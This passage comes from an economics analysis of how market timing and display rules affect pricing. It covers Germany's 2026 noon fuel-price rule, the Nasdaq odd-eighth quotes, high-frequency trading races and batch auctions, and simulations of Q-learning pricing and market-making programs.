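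Stations without a nearby competitor did not earn more after adopting pricing software. Where two stations competed, margins stayed the same if only one adopted it and rose if both did. Accounts of the study give the increase as either 28% or 38%. The increase appeared only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. This delay fits programs that gradually learn not to undercut each other better than it fits software that sets better prices from the start. The evidence is indirect, since it relies on guesses about which stations used the software and nobody could inspect the programs.

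By early 2026 the average station was changing its prices more than 20 times a day. Jung and colleagues report that daily price cycles had increased from one to seven or eight since the reporting system began. Six companies made 84% of sales.

### Choosing the hour

The war with Iran pushed up oil prices in March 2026. By 25 March, a litre of common E10 petrol cost almost 28 cents more than at the end of February, and a litre of diesel cost 51 cents more, according to tuenews. Germany's government responded with a package of fuel measures that included a noon rule.

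While parliament was considering it, Siemroth modelled which hour would be best. The model has two stations and two groups of drivers. Some compare prices, while others, such as people driving to work, buy at whichever station is nearest. If stations can set a new price every hour, the price in each hour is

price = c + τ/λ,

where c is the cost per litre, τ measures how much drivers dislike going to the more distant station, and λ is the share of drivers who compare prices. The fewer drivers compare, the higher the price.

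Siemroth used weekday petrol prices in February to estimate λ, the share of drivers comparing prices at a given hour. Petrol was most expensive at 7 a.m., at 187.92 cents a litre, and cheapest at 7 p.m., at 178.13 cents. Siemroth assumed a cost of 150 cents a litre and that all drivers compare prices in the cheapest hour, which makes τ equal to the 7 p.m. margin of 28.13 cents. The margin at 7 a.m. was 37.92 cents, so λ at that hour was 28.13/37.92, or about 0.74.

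If stations had to charge the same price at 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., with equal traffic at both times, the average λ would be 0.87 and the common price would be 182.3 cents, compared with an average of 183.0 cents under separate prices. The common price is lower because a station that overcharges commuters in the morning also loses bargain hunters in the evening. A rule that leads stations to charge one price all day therefore gives the lowest average price in this model, and Siemroth found that allowing increases only at 11 a.m. would do that. Morning commuters would pay less, but evening bargain hunters would pay more.

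Noon is only an hour later, but instead of becoming flat, German prices jumped at midday and fell until the next morning. A likely reason is that the model assumes that drivers fill up at their usual hours, a limitation Siemroth had warned about. Drivers who care about the price can move to the cheapest hour. If they all fill up before noon, λ rises in the morning and falls in the afternoon, and the model's formula then predicts cheap mornings and expensive afternoons.

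### What happened after 1 April

Bundesgesetzblatt's *Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpaket* (2026), the official text of the rule, allows stations to raise prices only once a day, at 12 o'clock, but to cut them at any time. It sets fines of up to €100,000 and also covers companies that dictate prices to the stations they supply.

Jung and colleagues, from the research institute ZEW and the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE), published the first evaluation within the month. They used prices from about 15,000 stations between 18 March and 15 April, roughly two weeks on either side of the change. They calculated the margin by subtracting taxes, fees and the wholesale price from each pump price. The wholesale price was the one at Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp, northern Europe's main trading hub for fuel. For example, if petrol costs €2.00 at the pump, of which about €1.12 is taxes and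 fees and 70 cents is the wholesale price, the margin is about 18 cents.

They then estimated how much margins jumped on 1 April, after allowing for each station's usual level, any steady trend, the day of the week, and holidays. Petrol margins rose by 5.7 to 6.4 cents a litre, depending on which of these they included. With value-added tax, a 5.7-cent rise in the margin adds about 6.8 cents a litre to the pump price, or €3.40 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

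For diesel, the estimate with all the controls was a rise of 2.3 cents, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is only weak evidence that the rule had no effect on diesel prices. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 2.6 cents to a rise of about 7.3, so an effect as large as the one on petrol is also possible. Diesel margins had swung by up to 15 cents in the two weeks before the rule, which would have hidden all but a very large effect.

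The rule made prices more predictable. Prices used to peak seven or eight times a day and now peak once, shortly after noon. The German government's *Bilanz des Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpakets* (2026), a response to questions from opposition MPs, reports six or seven price changes a day, down from between 20 and 22. The government considers this a success because drivers can rely on finding the price they saw in an app, or a lower one, when they arrive.

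Margins rose most at small and independent stations. At the large chains the rise in petrol margins was about 0.8 cents smaller. Jung and colleagues suggest that large chains worry more about their reputation and about the competition authority. The rise was also about 1.2 cents larger in southern Germany than in the west, and 0.7 to 0.9 cents larger in the east. (The study's introduction describes the effect in the east as weaker or absent, which its own estimates contradict.)

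### Why a limit on increases could raise prices

Collusion could explain the higher margins. The noon rule doesn't delay the punishment for undercutting, because a rival can still match a cut within minutes. It also gives every station the same time to raise prices, much as Thursday did in Perth, though here the law set the time. A station that wants to test a higher price can post it at noon, see what its rivals have done, and cut it again at 12:05 if they haven't followed. The airlines' weekend fare increases worked in a similar way, but the higher fares had to stay on sale for a day.

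Stations could also have raised prices without any coordination. A station that sets its price too high at noon can lower it immediately, but one that sets it too low can't raise it until the next day. If wholesale prices might rise overnight, the safe choice is to start high. Express' *Wirkt preistreibend* (2026) reports that Germany's largest motoring club, ADAC, gave this explanation to the news agency dpa. ADAC said oil companies were adding a risk premium to their prices because they had fewer chances to raise them. The same asymmetry raises the early price in Obradovits's model, although the stations' total profit in the model doesn't change.

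The two explanations predict different things in the long run. A risk premium should shrink when wholesale prices calm down. Coordination might grow, as it did in Perth, because stations gain experience with the noon increase. Four weeks of data from the middle of an oil crisis can't show which explanation is right.

FuelWatch avoids the asymmetry by barring both increases and cuts during the day, so a station that starts too high loses customers all day. A platform that wants to slow down price changes by software sellers should probably do the same, or at least require an increase to stay in place for some time before the seller can withdraw it. Although limiting only increases looks friendlier to buyers, it makes opening high safer for sellers, because they can cut a price more freely than they can raise it.

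### How far to trust the estimate

The rule began everywhere in Germany on the same day, so Jung and colleagues had no unaffected German stations to compare with. Their 424,000 observations cover only 29 days. Anything else that changed margins across the country in early April would look like an effect of the rule. The statistical margin of error, which runs from about 3 to 8 cents for petrol, accounts for ordinary day-to-day variation but not for such a nationwide change.

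The war is the most obvious other possible cause of the rise in margins. In ZEW's *The 12 O’Clock Fuel Regulation*, a press release about the study, co-author Jacob Schildknecht says that diesel prices had already risen sharply before the rule, while petrol prices adjusted more slowly. If petrol stations were still passing on earlier cost increases at the start of April, some of the rise in margins would have happened without the rule. The study averages wholesale prices over three days to allow for delays, but this would not capture a delay of weeks.

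But a gradual catch-up doesn't easily explain the timing. For two weeks, petrol margins had stayed within about 2 cents of their level on the eve of the rule, and then they jumped at once. A better test would compare Germany with a neighbour such as the Netherlands, which buys at nearly the same wholesale prices.

Easter is a smaller problem. Good Friday fell on 3 April and Easter Monday on 6 April. More people than usual were driving over the holiday, and the wholesale market was closed, so Jung and colleagues had to estimate wholesale prices from the price of crude oil. The effect on petrol margins peaked at about 8 cents in that first week, so Easter may have inflated the peak. The effect then settled at slightly under 6 cents, which the holiday can't easily explain.

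The government's figures fit the study less well. The government told MPs that the gap between pump and wholesale prices rose on 1 April, fell, peaked again on 8 April and then dropped sharply to roughly its late-March level. If this is right, the increase lasted little more than a week.

The two may disagree because they measured different gaps. Jung and colleagues subtract a price in the Dutch and Belgian ports, so their "retail" margin also includes transport and whatever German refineries and wholesalers earn. The government also said that the gap between crude oil and wholesale petrol widened in early April and stayed wide. If the government was using German wholesale prices, part of the money may have gone to refineries and wholesalers rather than to stations. Drivers would still have paid more, but a rule about pump prices would be a less likely cause.

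A second evaluation, *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy*, used a different statistical method, which forecasts prices without the rule and compares them with actual prices. It found that petrol prices rose by nearly 5 cents and diesel prices did not change noticeably. The first result is therefore less likely to depend on the choice of model. The second evaluation does less to separate the rule's effect from the war's, because both studies cover the same market in the same month.

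### The ministry's reply

A spokesman for the economy ministry said that the study "simply plots the price curve" and doesn't show how much fuel people bought at each price, according to RTÉ's *German petrol price control law has backfired*. This objection is fair in principle, because the average price over the day can rise even if most drivers pay less by buying in the cheap hours.

Carsten Müller, who chairs the association of independent stations, told dpa that customers had understood the rule very quickly and now fill up before noon. But the hourly estimates suggest that they save little, if anything, compared with before the rule. The change in petrol margins was about 5 cents lower at 7 a.m. than at midnight, and about 4 cents higher at noon. These differences roughly cancel out over the day, so margins at midnight must have risen by close to the overall figure of about 6 cents. Even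 at 7 a.m., when the rule helped drivers most, margins were therefore about a cent higher than before.

In February, prices had also been highest at 7 a.m., almost 10 cents above those at 7 p.m. Someone who used to fill up in the evening therefore couldn't get the old price back by switching to the morning. People who kept filling up in the evening did even worse. *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (Rengier and Preetz, 2026) notes that refuelling peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., which is no longer the cheapest part of the day. An expert had suggested to parliament that 8 p.m. would be a better time for the daily increase.

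Data on sales volumes would make the estimate more precise but are unlikely to change it from a rise to a fall. The lack of a comparison group is a more serious weakness.

### Calls for abolition

The coalition parties and the Greens had supported the rule in committee, expecting it to make prices more reliable and hold them down. The far-right AfD objected that companies would be less able to react to sudden cost changes, which could raise average prices and hurt independent stations, as Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2026) records. The AfD's prediction about average prices looks right for petrol, but it is less clear that the rule hurt independent stations, since their margins rose the most.

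Many independent stations nevertheless oppose the rule. In a survey by their association that Express reported in August, about two thirds of the companies that replied wanted to abolish it, and nearly a seventh wanted a thorough revision. The 132 companies that replied run more than 850 stations but make up only about a quarter of the association's members, and companies with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Müller complained of artificial rushes before noon and empty forecourts afterwards. A higher margin per litre may not make up for selling fewer litres or having to pay more staff at midday.

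By September, ADAC was also calling for abolition, though it acknowledged that the rule had greatly reduced the number of price changes, according to dpa-AFX's *ADAC fordert Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026). The state of Schleswig-Holstein brought the question to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, for its session on 25 September, dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) reported. By then, according to n-tv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026), drivers knew when to fill up, but the hoped-for lower prices had not come. The government can suspend the rule without a new law, but only if both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat agree.

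It also plans a cap on fuel prices from January 2027. *Geplanter Spritpreisdeckel würde vor allem tägliche Preisspitzen begrenzen* (2026), from RWI, an economic research institute in Essen, applied the cap's formula to prices in 2025 and 2026. The cap would have lowered some daily price peaks but saved an average driver only between two and just over five euros a year.

The economy ministry must report on the noon rule after its first year, but the rule's effect will be difficult to separate from other influences on prices. The government cut fuel tax by about 17 cents a litre for two months from May, and Express' *Gesetz passiert Parlament* (2026) reported another cut of about the same size from October. Each cut moved pump prices by roughly three times the effect the ministry has to measure.

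### Raising prices at exactly twelve

Stations report every price change to the Federal Cartel Office, so breaches are easy to find. The government told MPs that breaches made up less than 3% of all price changes in the first month, and well over 90% of these breaches happened between 11:30 and 12:30. It took this as a sign that many were technical faults.

The 3% figure overstates compliance because most price changes are cuts, which are legal at any time. If a station makes six or seven changes a day and only one is an increase, deviations equal to 3% of all changes could be nearly a fifth of the increases. Most deviations were still close to noon, so the daily pattern remained.

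The problem continued after the first month. Express reported in August that Schleswig-Holstein was examining more than 21,000 possible breaches, that Berlin had recorded 6,600 in April and May, and that the Federal Cartel Office had seen deviations rise again. The states are responsible for the fines, and nobody collects national figures on them.

In the survey of independent stations, only 45.5% of companies could raise prices at all their stations automatically at exactly 12 o'clock. Almost two thirds said the clocks in the systems involved showed different times. The authorities had already contacted about one company in eight, regarding at least 423 incidents in total. The association's managing director, Daniel Kaddik, argued that it is disproportionate to fine a company because its system was two or three minutes off.

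The difficulty comes from stations setting their own prices and the state checking them afterwards. An online marketplace could refuse any increase that arrives at the wrong time, as the FCC's bidding software refused bids with unusual digits. The marketplace would time every change by its own clock, so no seller could gain by raising its price a few minutes late, after seeing the others' prices.

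## Stock exchanges: dealer quotes, batch auctions and speed bumps

A stock exchange runs trading on its own computers, so it can enforce a timing rule by refusing or holding back any order that breaks it. Some exchanges have used this power to slow the fastest traders or clear trades in batches. Those reforms dealt with wasteful competition rather than collusion. An earlier reform on Nasdaq, an American stock market, dealt with suspected coordination among dealers by giving them new competitors.

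### The missing eighths

In the early 1990s, investors bought and sold Nasdaq shares through dealers. A dealer quotes a bid, at which it will buy, and a higher ask, at which it will sell. It makes money from the gap between them, called the spread. Prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents.

Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, looked at 100 actively traded stocks. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as 20⅛ or 20⅜. If every price is a multiple of a quarter, the spread can't be less than 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth.

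A convention like this is easy to keep. The dealers only had to avoid half of the possible prices, not agree on what each share was worth, and the screen showed the name of any dealer who broke the convention. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) suggest that other dealers could then harass that dealer or refuse to trade with it. They predicted that dealers would use odd price steps more often where they could post quotes anonymously, and the data supported this prediction.

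Not everyone accepted that this was collusion. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* attributes the wide spreads to "preference trading", in which a broker sends its customers' orders to a favoured dealer who promises to match the best price on the screen. A dealer who narrows the spread then wins few extra orders, because most are already promised to other dealers. In the condition for lasting collusion, D is hardly higher than C, so spreads can stay wide without the threat of punishment.

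Another possibility was that these stocks were expensive to deal in. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, examined stocks that left Nasdaq for other exchanges. Spreads were wide on stocks whose dealers had avoided odd eighths, and they fell sharply after the move. They fell only slightly on stocks whose dealers had used every eighth. If high dealing costs had caused the wide spreads, the spreads should have stayed wide on the new exchange. Barclay was a consultant to the investors suing the dealers, but the comparison is sensible.

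The most telling evidence was how dealers reacted when newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco, Intel and Microsoft began using odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The dealers' costs and their arrangements with brokers could not have changed that much overnight.

Investors filed lawsuits that summer, and the dealers paid about $1 billion to settle them. In 1996 the Justice Department reached a separate settlement with 24 dealers, who had to record some of their traders' telephone calls and let officials listen. The settlement bound only those firms, and the monitoring was meant to detect explicit agreements. Dealers can avoid odd eighths without such an agreement.

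### Letting customers compete

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, instead introduced new order-handling rules in stages from 20 January 1997. One rule covered limit orders, which name the worst price a customer will accept. Dealers generally had to show the market any customer's limit order that was better than their own quote. Dealers had also been offering each other better prices on private trading systems than they offered the public. The other rule required those prices to appear on Nasdaq too.

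Suppose every dealer is buying at $20 and selling at $20.25, and a customer offers to sell at $20.125. Before 1997, the dealer who received that order could hide it and keep selling at $20.25. Under the new rules, the whole market saw the lower price. The customer had no reason to protect the dealers' spread, and the dealers could hardly punish someone who might not trade again for months.

The rule works under either explanation of the missing eighths. If the dealers were colluding, it brought in sellers who weren't part of the arrangement. If preference trading caused them, dealers who had promised to match the best price on the screen now had to match the customer's price.

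Barclay, Christie and colleagues (1999), in *Effects of Market Reform on the Trading Costs and Depths of Nasdaq Stocks*, found that spreads fell by about 30%. They could measure the change before the rules reached the rest of the market because the SEC had started with a small group of stocks. Weston (2000), in *Competition on the Nasdaq and the impact of recent market reforms*, found that changes in dealers' inventory and information costs couldn't explain the drop. The gap between spreads on Nasdaq and on the New York Stock Exchange shrank greatly, and some dealers left the business. This suggests that the rules cut into profits that competition should have removed earlier.

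After the airline decrees, the same few carriers still watched each other's fares, and fares rose again. The Nasdaq rules changed who could set the best price, which is probably a large part of why they worked better, although the dealers were also under legal pressure at the time.

### A race that somebody always wins

Today's electronic traders compete intensely, but much of the competition is over who can react a few millionths of a second sooner. This is wasteful, but it is a different problem from collusion, and a rule that fixes one won't necessarily fix the other.

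Most exchanges run continuously and process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a trading firm offers 1,000 shares at £10.01. A related price jumps in Chicago, and everybody can see that the shares are now worth £10.05. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer. Five other firms, all equally fast, send orders to buy at £10.01. The exchange processes whichever message arrives first.

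The firm that made the offer has a one-in-six chance of cancelling in time. Otherwise one of the others buys the shares and gains £40, so the firm's expected loss is about £33. By making the offer, it also gives up a one-in-six chance of winning £40 as a buyer, which is worth about £7. It will therefore offer shares only if ordinary customers pay it £40 in spreads for every such jump. If there are 20 ordinary trades of 1,000 shares between jumps, customers pay £2 per trade to cover races they take no part in.

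Now suppose one of the six buys a connection that is five microseconds faster and wins every race. The others have to buy the same connection. Each then has a one-in-six chance of winning again, but all six have paid for the equipment.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, examined one such race, to profit from price gaps between a fund that tracks the American S&P 500 share index and futures contracts on the same index. They estimated that it was worth about $75 million a year. As firms got faster, the typical opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the typical profit on each stayed about the same.

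### Clearing in batches

Budish and his co-authors proposed frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a set interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then clear them together at one price. They argued that treating time as continuous was the root of the problem.

In the example, the cancellation might reach the exchange five microseconds after the first order to buy, but both would nearly always arrive before the interval ended. The exchange would then remove the offer before matching anything. Being five microseconds faster would help only if the news came in the last five microseconds of the interval, which is 1/20,000 of an interval lasting a tenth of a second.

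Even if the firm failed to cancel, it would lose little, because five rivals would compete on price for the same 1,000 shares. A rival bidding £10.01 could be outbid at £10.02, so the bids would rise to about £10.05. Since everyone in the auction trades at one price, the firm would sell its shares for roughly what they were worth.

### What the race costs

Ordinary market data doesn't show these races because it leaves out failed attempts to trade. If six firms try to buy the same shares and one succeeds, the data shows only that one trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used a regulator's powers to obtain every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about shares in the 350 largest British companies over nine weeks in 2015, including messages from failed attempts.

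An average stock among the top 100 had 537 races a day, about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner had arrived slightly later, and small random delays inside the exchange's computers decided the result. Races made up around a fifth of trading in these stocks.

The average race was worth only about £2, and roughly one in five lost money within a second, but the total was large. Aquilina and his co-authors expressed it as a tax of 0.0053% on trading outside the races, or 53p on a £10,000 trade. Investors effectively paid a spread of just over £3 on the same trade, so ending the races could cut that cost by 17%. They estimated the sums at stake in share markets worldwide at about $5 billion a year.

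The 17% figure was calculated without a trial, on the assumptions that a new design would end the races completely and that competition would pass the savings on to investors. The second assumption calls for some caution because six firms won 82% of the races. A small group of firms that meets hundreds of times a day in every stock could learn to coordinate, even if its members are currently spending heavily to beat each other.

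### Speed bumps, periodic auctions and Taiwan

No large exchange has replaced continuous trading with the proposed auctions. Exchanges have tried smaller changes.

The best known is a speed bump. IEX, a trading venue that the SEC approved as an exchange in June 2016, sends incoming orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable that delays them by 350 microseconds. The delay protects orders that IEX reprices itself. For example, an investor can ask IEX to keep an order halfway between the best bid and ask across all exchanges. When those prices move, IEX can update the order while a fast trader's message is still in the cable. An equal delay for everyone wouldn't help the firm in the example, since its cancellation would be held up as long as the orders to buy.

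Rival exchanges and trading firms objected that rules protecting the best available price would force brokers to send orders to IEX, where the price could change during the delay. The SEC decided that the delay was too short to matter. NYSE American copied the 350-microsecond delay in 2017 but dropped it two years later. In 2020 the SEC also approved an order type that IEX reprices when its software predicts a price change. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged that approval in court and lost in 2022.

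Other exchanges proposed delaying only the traders who accept a quote, not those who post one. That would protect the firm in the example, because its cancellation would not be delayed. Critics worry that dealers could then post attractive prices and withdraw them whenever somebody tried to trade. The SEC rejected one such plan, from the exchange operator Cboe, in 2020. Aquilina and colleagues list five speed-bump proposals from 2015 to 2019 and see no broad agreement among regulators about what, if anything, to do.

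In Europe, several venues run periodic auctions, which typically start when a buyer and a seller could trade and last up to a tenth of a second. They grew quickly in 2018, after new European rules capped trading on "dark" venues that don't display orders, and regulators suspected that some traders were using the auctions to get around the caps. The auctions account for a small share of trading and run alongside continuous markets, so they protect the investors who choose them but don't end the race for speed elsewhere.

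Taiwan went in the opposite direction on 23 March 2020, when its stock exchange switched to continuous trading after years of matching orders in batches, most recently every five seconds. The switch is hard to use as a test of batching because it happened in the month when the pandemic sent share prices crashing around the world, so a simple comparison of spreads before and after would mostly measure the crash. Taiwan's batches were also fifty times as long as the ones Budish and colleagues suggested, which makes waiting a more serious drawback.

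Exchanges have reasons to avoid batching. In a talk published by the venture capital firm a16z crypto, Budish discussed how modern exchanges make money from data and speed rather than trading fees. Batching would undermine one of the products of an exchange that sells fast connections. If an exchange were the only one to batch, its traders would also have to wait for the next batch while prices changed on every other venue.

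### Does batching prevent coordination?

Batch auctions show that a clearing rule can change what traders compete over. They weren't designed to stop collusion, and there is little reason to think they would stop it on their own.

A delay of a tenth of a second is much too short to affect the condition for lasting collusion, which even FuelWatch's full-day delay barely changed. The information traders get from each batch matters more. If the exchange publishes only the price and the total quantity, traders are in much the same position as the lysine producers before they began sharing their output figures. But a continuous market can also hide traders' names, so this protection comes from the disclosure rule rather than from batching.

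Batching could even help learning programs coordinate, because it makes them all act at the same moment. The bidding programs that Banchio and Skrzypacz studied drifted back to low bids when both happened to try them at about the same time. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) describes a similar argument that pricing programs arrive at high prices because they experiment simultaneously and learn slowly. On this account, the programs' apparent punishments have the same causes and don't produce the high prices.

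In *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022), programs acting as market makers (firms that continuously quote prices) all posted quotes at the same time and learned to cooperate without communicating. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because their payoffs resembled a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is each player's best choice if the others cooperate too. The programs had to find the cooperative outcome together, but once they did, they had no reason to undercut each other.

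### Learning programs that trade on news

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies traders who do have a reason to cheat. In its simulated market, a few Q-learning programs receive information about what an asset is worth and decide how much to trade. Other traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, which adds noise. A market maker sees the combined orders and sets one price for the period.

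The programs can gain by holding back. Suppose two funds learn that a $100 share is really worth $110, and every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price by 25 cents. If each buys 10,000 shares, the price rises to $105 and each earns $50,000. If one buys 15,000 instead, the price rises to $106.25, and that fund earns $56,250 while the other earns only $37,500. If each maximizes its own profit given what the other buys, each buys about 13,300 shares and earns about $44,400. Both funds therefore earn more if they both hold back, but the people selling to them get $105 a share instead of $106.67, and the price stays further from the share's true value.

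The programs learned this kind of restraint in two different ways, depending on how noisy the market was.

In markets with little noise, the trading programs used the last price as a signal. If it had moved only moderately in response to news, they kept trading cautiously. A large move suggested that somebody had traded aggressively, so they all traded aggressively for a while before returning to caution. This reward-punishment scheme worked without any program seeing another's orders. It also needed many investors who pay no attention to news, because without them the programs could infer too little from the price.

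In noisier markets the scheme broke down, but the programs often went on earning too much because of a bias in how they learned. Suppose a program places a large order when other people happen to be buying too. The price jumps, the program does badly, and it lowers its estimate of how well large orders pay off. It may then stop placing them and never find out that it was unlucky. If it is lucky instead, it keeps placing large orders and soon learns that they aren't as good as they seemed. The programs therefore correct their estimates of risky actions when those are too high, but may not when they are too low, and so they end up too cautious.

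Dou and colleagues call the two routes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Making prices harder to interpret should disrupt the first, but it would not reduce the second and might make it worse.

Both arose in a market that pools each period's orders and trades them at one price, much as a batch auction does. This is good evidence that coordination can occur even when orders are cleared together, but the experiments had no continuous market for comparison, so they don't show that clearing orders together causes it.

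In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion". He counted 322 uses of its variants in 44 pages and asked how there could be a secret agreement when the economists themselves say there was none. An agreement matters for whether anyone has broken the law, but the person selling shares at $105 loses the same amount with or without one.

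### Market makers that can't punish

*Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) tests whether the programs are simply bad at competing. In its experiment, two Q-learning market makers quoted prices to a million customers, one after another. The programs had no memory of earlier quotes or trades, so they couldn't punish a price cut, and being bad at competing was the only possible explanation for any uncompetitive prices.

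Each customer wanted to buy one share, which was equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. Customers had some information about the value, so they were more likely to buy when it was 4. A market maker that charged the average value of 2 would therefore lose money. The break-even price was 2.68, and with prices in steps of 0.1, competition should have brought the programs' prices down to 2.8 at most. In 1,000 runs, their final prices averaged 4.97.

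When the programs shared the customers at a price of 5, each earned an average of 0.30 per customer. A program could have raised that average to 0.59 by charging 4.90, but it had no access to these averages. At 4.90, about 70% of customers would buy nothing, 21% would buy a share worth 4, for a profit of 0.90, and only about 8% would buy a worthless share, for a profit of 4.90. A program could therefore try the lower price many times and earn nothing most of the time.

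The programs had few chances to resolve this. Each tried a random price about 12,500 times over the whole run, or roughly 90 times for each of its 139 possible prices, and nearly all of these trials came early. Prices fell at first, when undercutting raised profits enough for the programs to detect the gain. They stopped falling when the gains became too small to detect amid the noise.

Undercutting was harder to learn when the other program was also learning. When Colliard and colleagues fixed one market maker's price at 5, the other learned to charge 4.90 after about 46,000 customers on average. When both were learning, each had to estimate the value of a price cut while its rival's price kept changing.

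More experimentation by the programs made the outcome much more competitive, which suggests an agent-level measure. But the owners wouldn't choose it themselves, because experiments cost money and when one program learns to undercut, its rival eventually learns to do the same, leaving both worse off. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* estimates that the programs might need billions of trades to learn to compete, more than they would ever get in a changing market.

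Prices also fell steadily as the number of market makers rose from two to ten, even though two should be enough in theory. When more market makers share the customers at the going price, each gains more by undercutting the others, and the gain is easier to notice. An exchange can encourage more market makers to compete by making it easy for new firms to join, much as the Nasdaq rules did.

The programs also reacted unevenly to changes in risk. When dealing temporarily became riskier, they raised their prices within a few hundred customers and lowered them only gradually afterwards. When dealing became safer than usual, their current prices earned even more than before, so the programs didn't search for new ones and prices didn't fall.

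These programs started with no information about demand or the number of rivals, whereas a real trading firm would start with years of data. The results are therefore a poor guide to how large spreads would be in practice. They do suggest that hiding competitors' quotes would achieve nothing against programs of this kind, which did not use those quotes.

Market-making programs that learn don't always end up with wide spreads. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), one program took much of another's business and narrowed the average spread. But it was playing a zero-sum game against its rival, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so the two had nothing to gain by cooperating. The result is therefore better evidence of how the programs' objectives affect spreads than of how the market's rules do.

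### The smallest price step

Exchanges and regulators also choose the tick, the smallest amount by which prices may differ. The usual view is that a smaller tick makes competition easier, and a short calculation supports it.

Suppose two market makers split all customers equally at a price m ticks above cost, so each earns an average of m/2 ticks per customer. Either could undercut the other by one tick, serve everybody and earn m − 1. This is more profitable only if m − 1 is greater than m/2, that is, if m is more than 2. They can therefore stay two ticks above cost without any threat of punishment. That is 25 cents when the tick is an eighth of a dollar and 2 cents when it is a penny. The Nasdaq dealers had in effect doubled their tick by avoiding odd eighths.

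Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, extended this reasoning to market-making programs that learn without seeing each other's prices. They proved that several kinds of program settle at a price where neither would gain by changing its price for one round. There are often several such prices, and the programs may well settle on a profitable one. As the tick shrinks, though, all these prices move closer to the competitive benchmark, so the regulator can cap the excess profit by choosing a small tick. The drawback is that the programs then take longer to settle.

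Colliard and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They tried five ticks from 1 down to 0.01. Spreads widened as the tick fell from 1 to 0.1, and narrowed only slightly below that. A smaller tick makes undercutting more attractive, but it also gives the programs more prices to test. A program could try each of the 13 prices about 960 times with a tick of 1, but each of the 1,399 prices only about nine times with a tick of 0.01. When the researchers let the programs experiment proportionally more, smaller ticks produced narrower spreads, as the usual view predicts.

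The two findings can be reconciled because the cap applies only to programs that settle on prices where neither could gain by changing its own. Ordinary Q-learning programs may not settle on such prices, as Cartea and colleagues showed, and those in the other experiment were charging 4.97 when the cap was 2.8. One version of Q-learning that does settle there updates its estimates for every price after each round, not just for the price it charged. It has the same kind of information as bidders who learn the lowest bid that would have won. A small tick may therefore work best alongside a rule that lets market makers see what their other prices would have earned.

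This has some practical relevance because American regulators have moved to cut the tick from a penny to half a cent for some stocks. The simulations suggest that the effect of the cut depends on whether trading firms retune their software, which a regulator can't see from the quotes alone. They don't show that the cut will backfire.

### Paying for better quotes

An exchange can also reward market makers directly. More than half of American stock exchanges pay a rebate to the firm that posts a quote and charge a fee to whoever trades against it. Since 2005 the SEC has capped the fee at 0.3 cents a share, which in practice limits the rebate too.

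Han (2022), in *Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?*, tested whether rebates could narrow the wide spreads set by Q-learning market makers. A rebate makes each trade more profitable, so a market maker has more to gain by attracting extra orders with a better quote. But quotes move in whole ticks, so if the rebate is too small to make a one-tick improvement worthwhile, spreads stay the same and investors also pay the fee that funds the rebate. Han concludes that regulators may need to set a minimum rebate as well as a maximum fee.

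Rebates helped only if investors were sensitive to trading costs, since otherwise the market makers charged the highest price they could. Volatile prices made cooperation easier and raised the rebate needed to disrupt it, sometimes so much that the fee cancelled out the benefit. With enough market makers in the simulation, the fees only made trading more expensive.

Han relied on simulation partly because the real experiment never took place. In 2018 the SEC planned to vary fees for selected groups of stocks and compare them with a control group. Major exchanges sued, and in June 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC had exceeded its authority.

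## Simulated sellers: timing, price visibility and display rules

FuelWatch made petrol stations in Perth change their prices at the same moment and also published every price, so it is hard to tell which rule helped the companies settle on Thursday increases. Researchers can separate such effects in a simulation by changing one rule and keeping everything else the same. Most of the simulated sellers in these studies are Q-learning programs like those of Calvano and colleagues, so the results are a better guide to the direction of a rule's effect than to its size.

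### Updating in and out of step

Calvano and colleagues' programs always changed their prices at the same time. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, instead gave each of two programs its own random clock. When one program's turn comes, the other changes its price at the same moment with probability q. The programs always update together if q is 1 and practically never do if q is 0.

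In a real market, q would depend on what prompts a price change. Two retailers' programs might both react to the same surge in demand, or one might monitor the other's website and update its price in response to changes there. Where sellers submit prices through a marketplace's system, as on Amazon, the marketplace could set q through an environment rule that determines when each change takes effect.

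Conjeaud and colleagues tested three designs, which differ in what a program knows when it chooses a price:

- nothing except the profits its own prices have earned;
- its own last price and the rival's average price since its last update;
- its own last price and the rival's current price.

### How sellers that see nothing reach high prices

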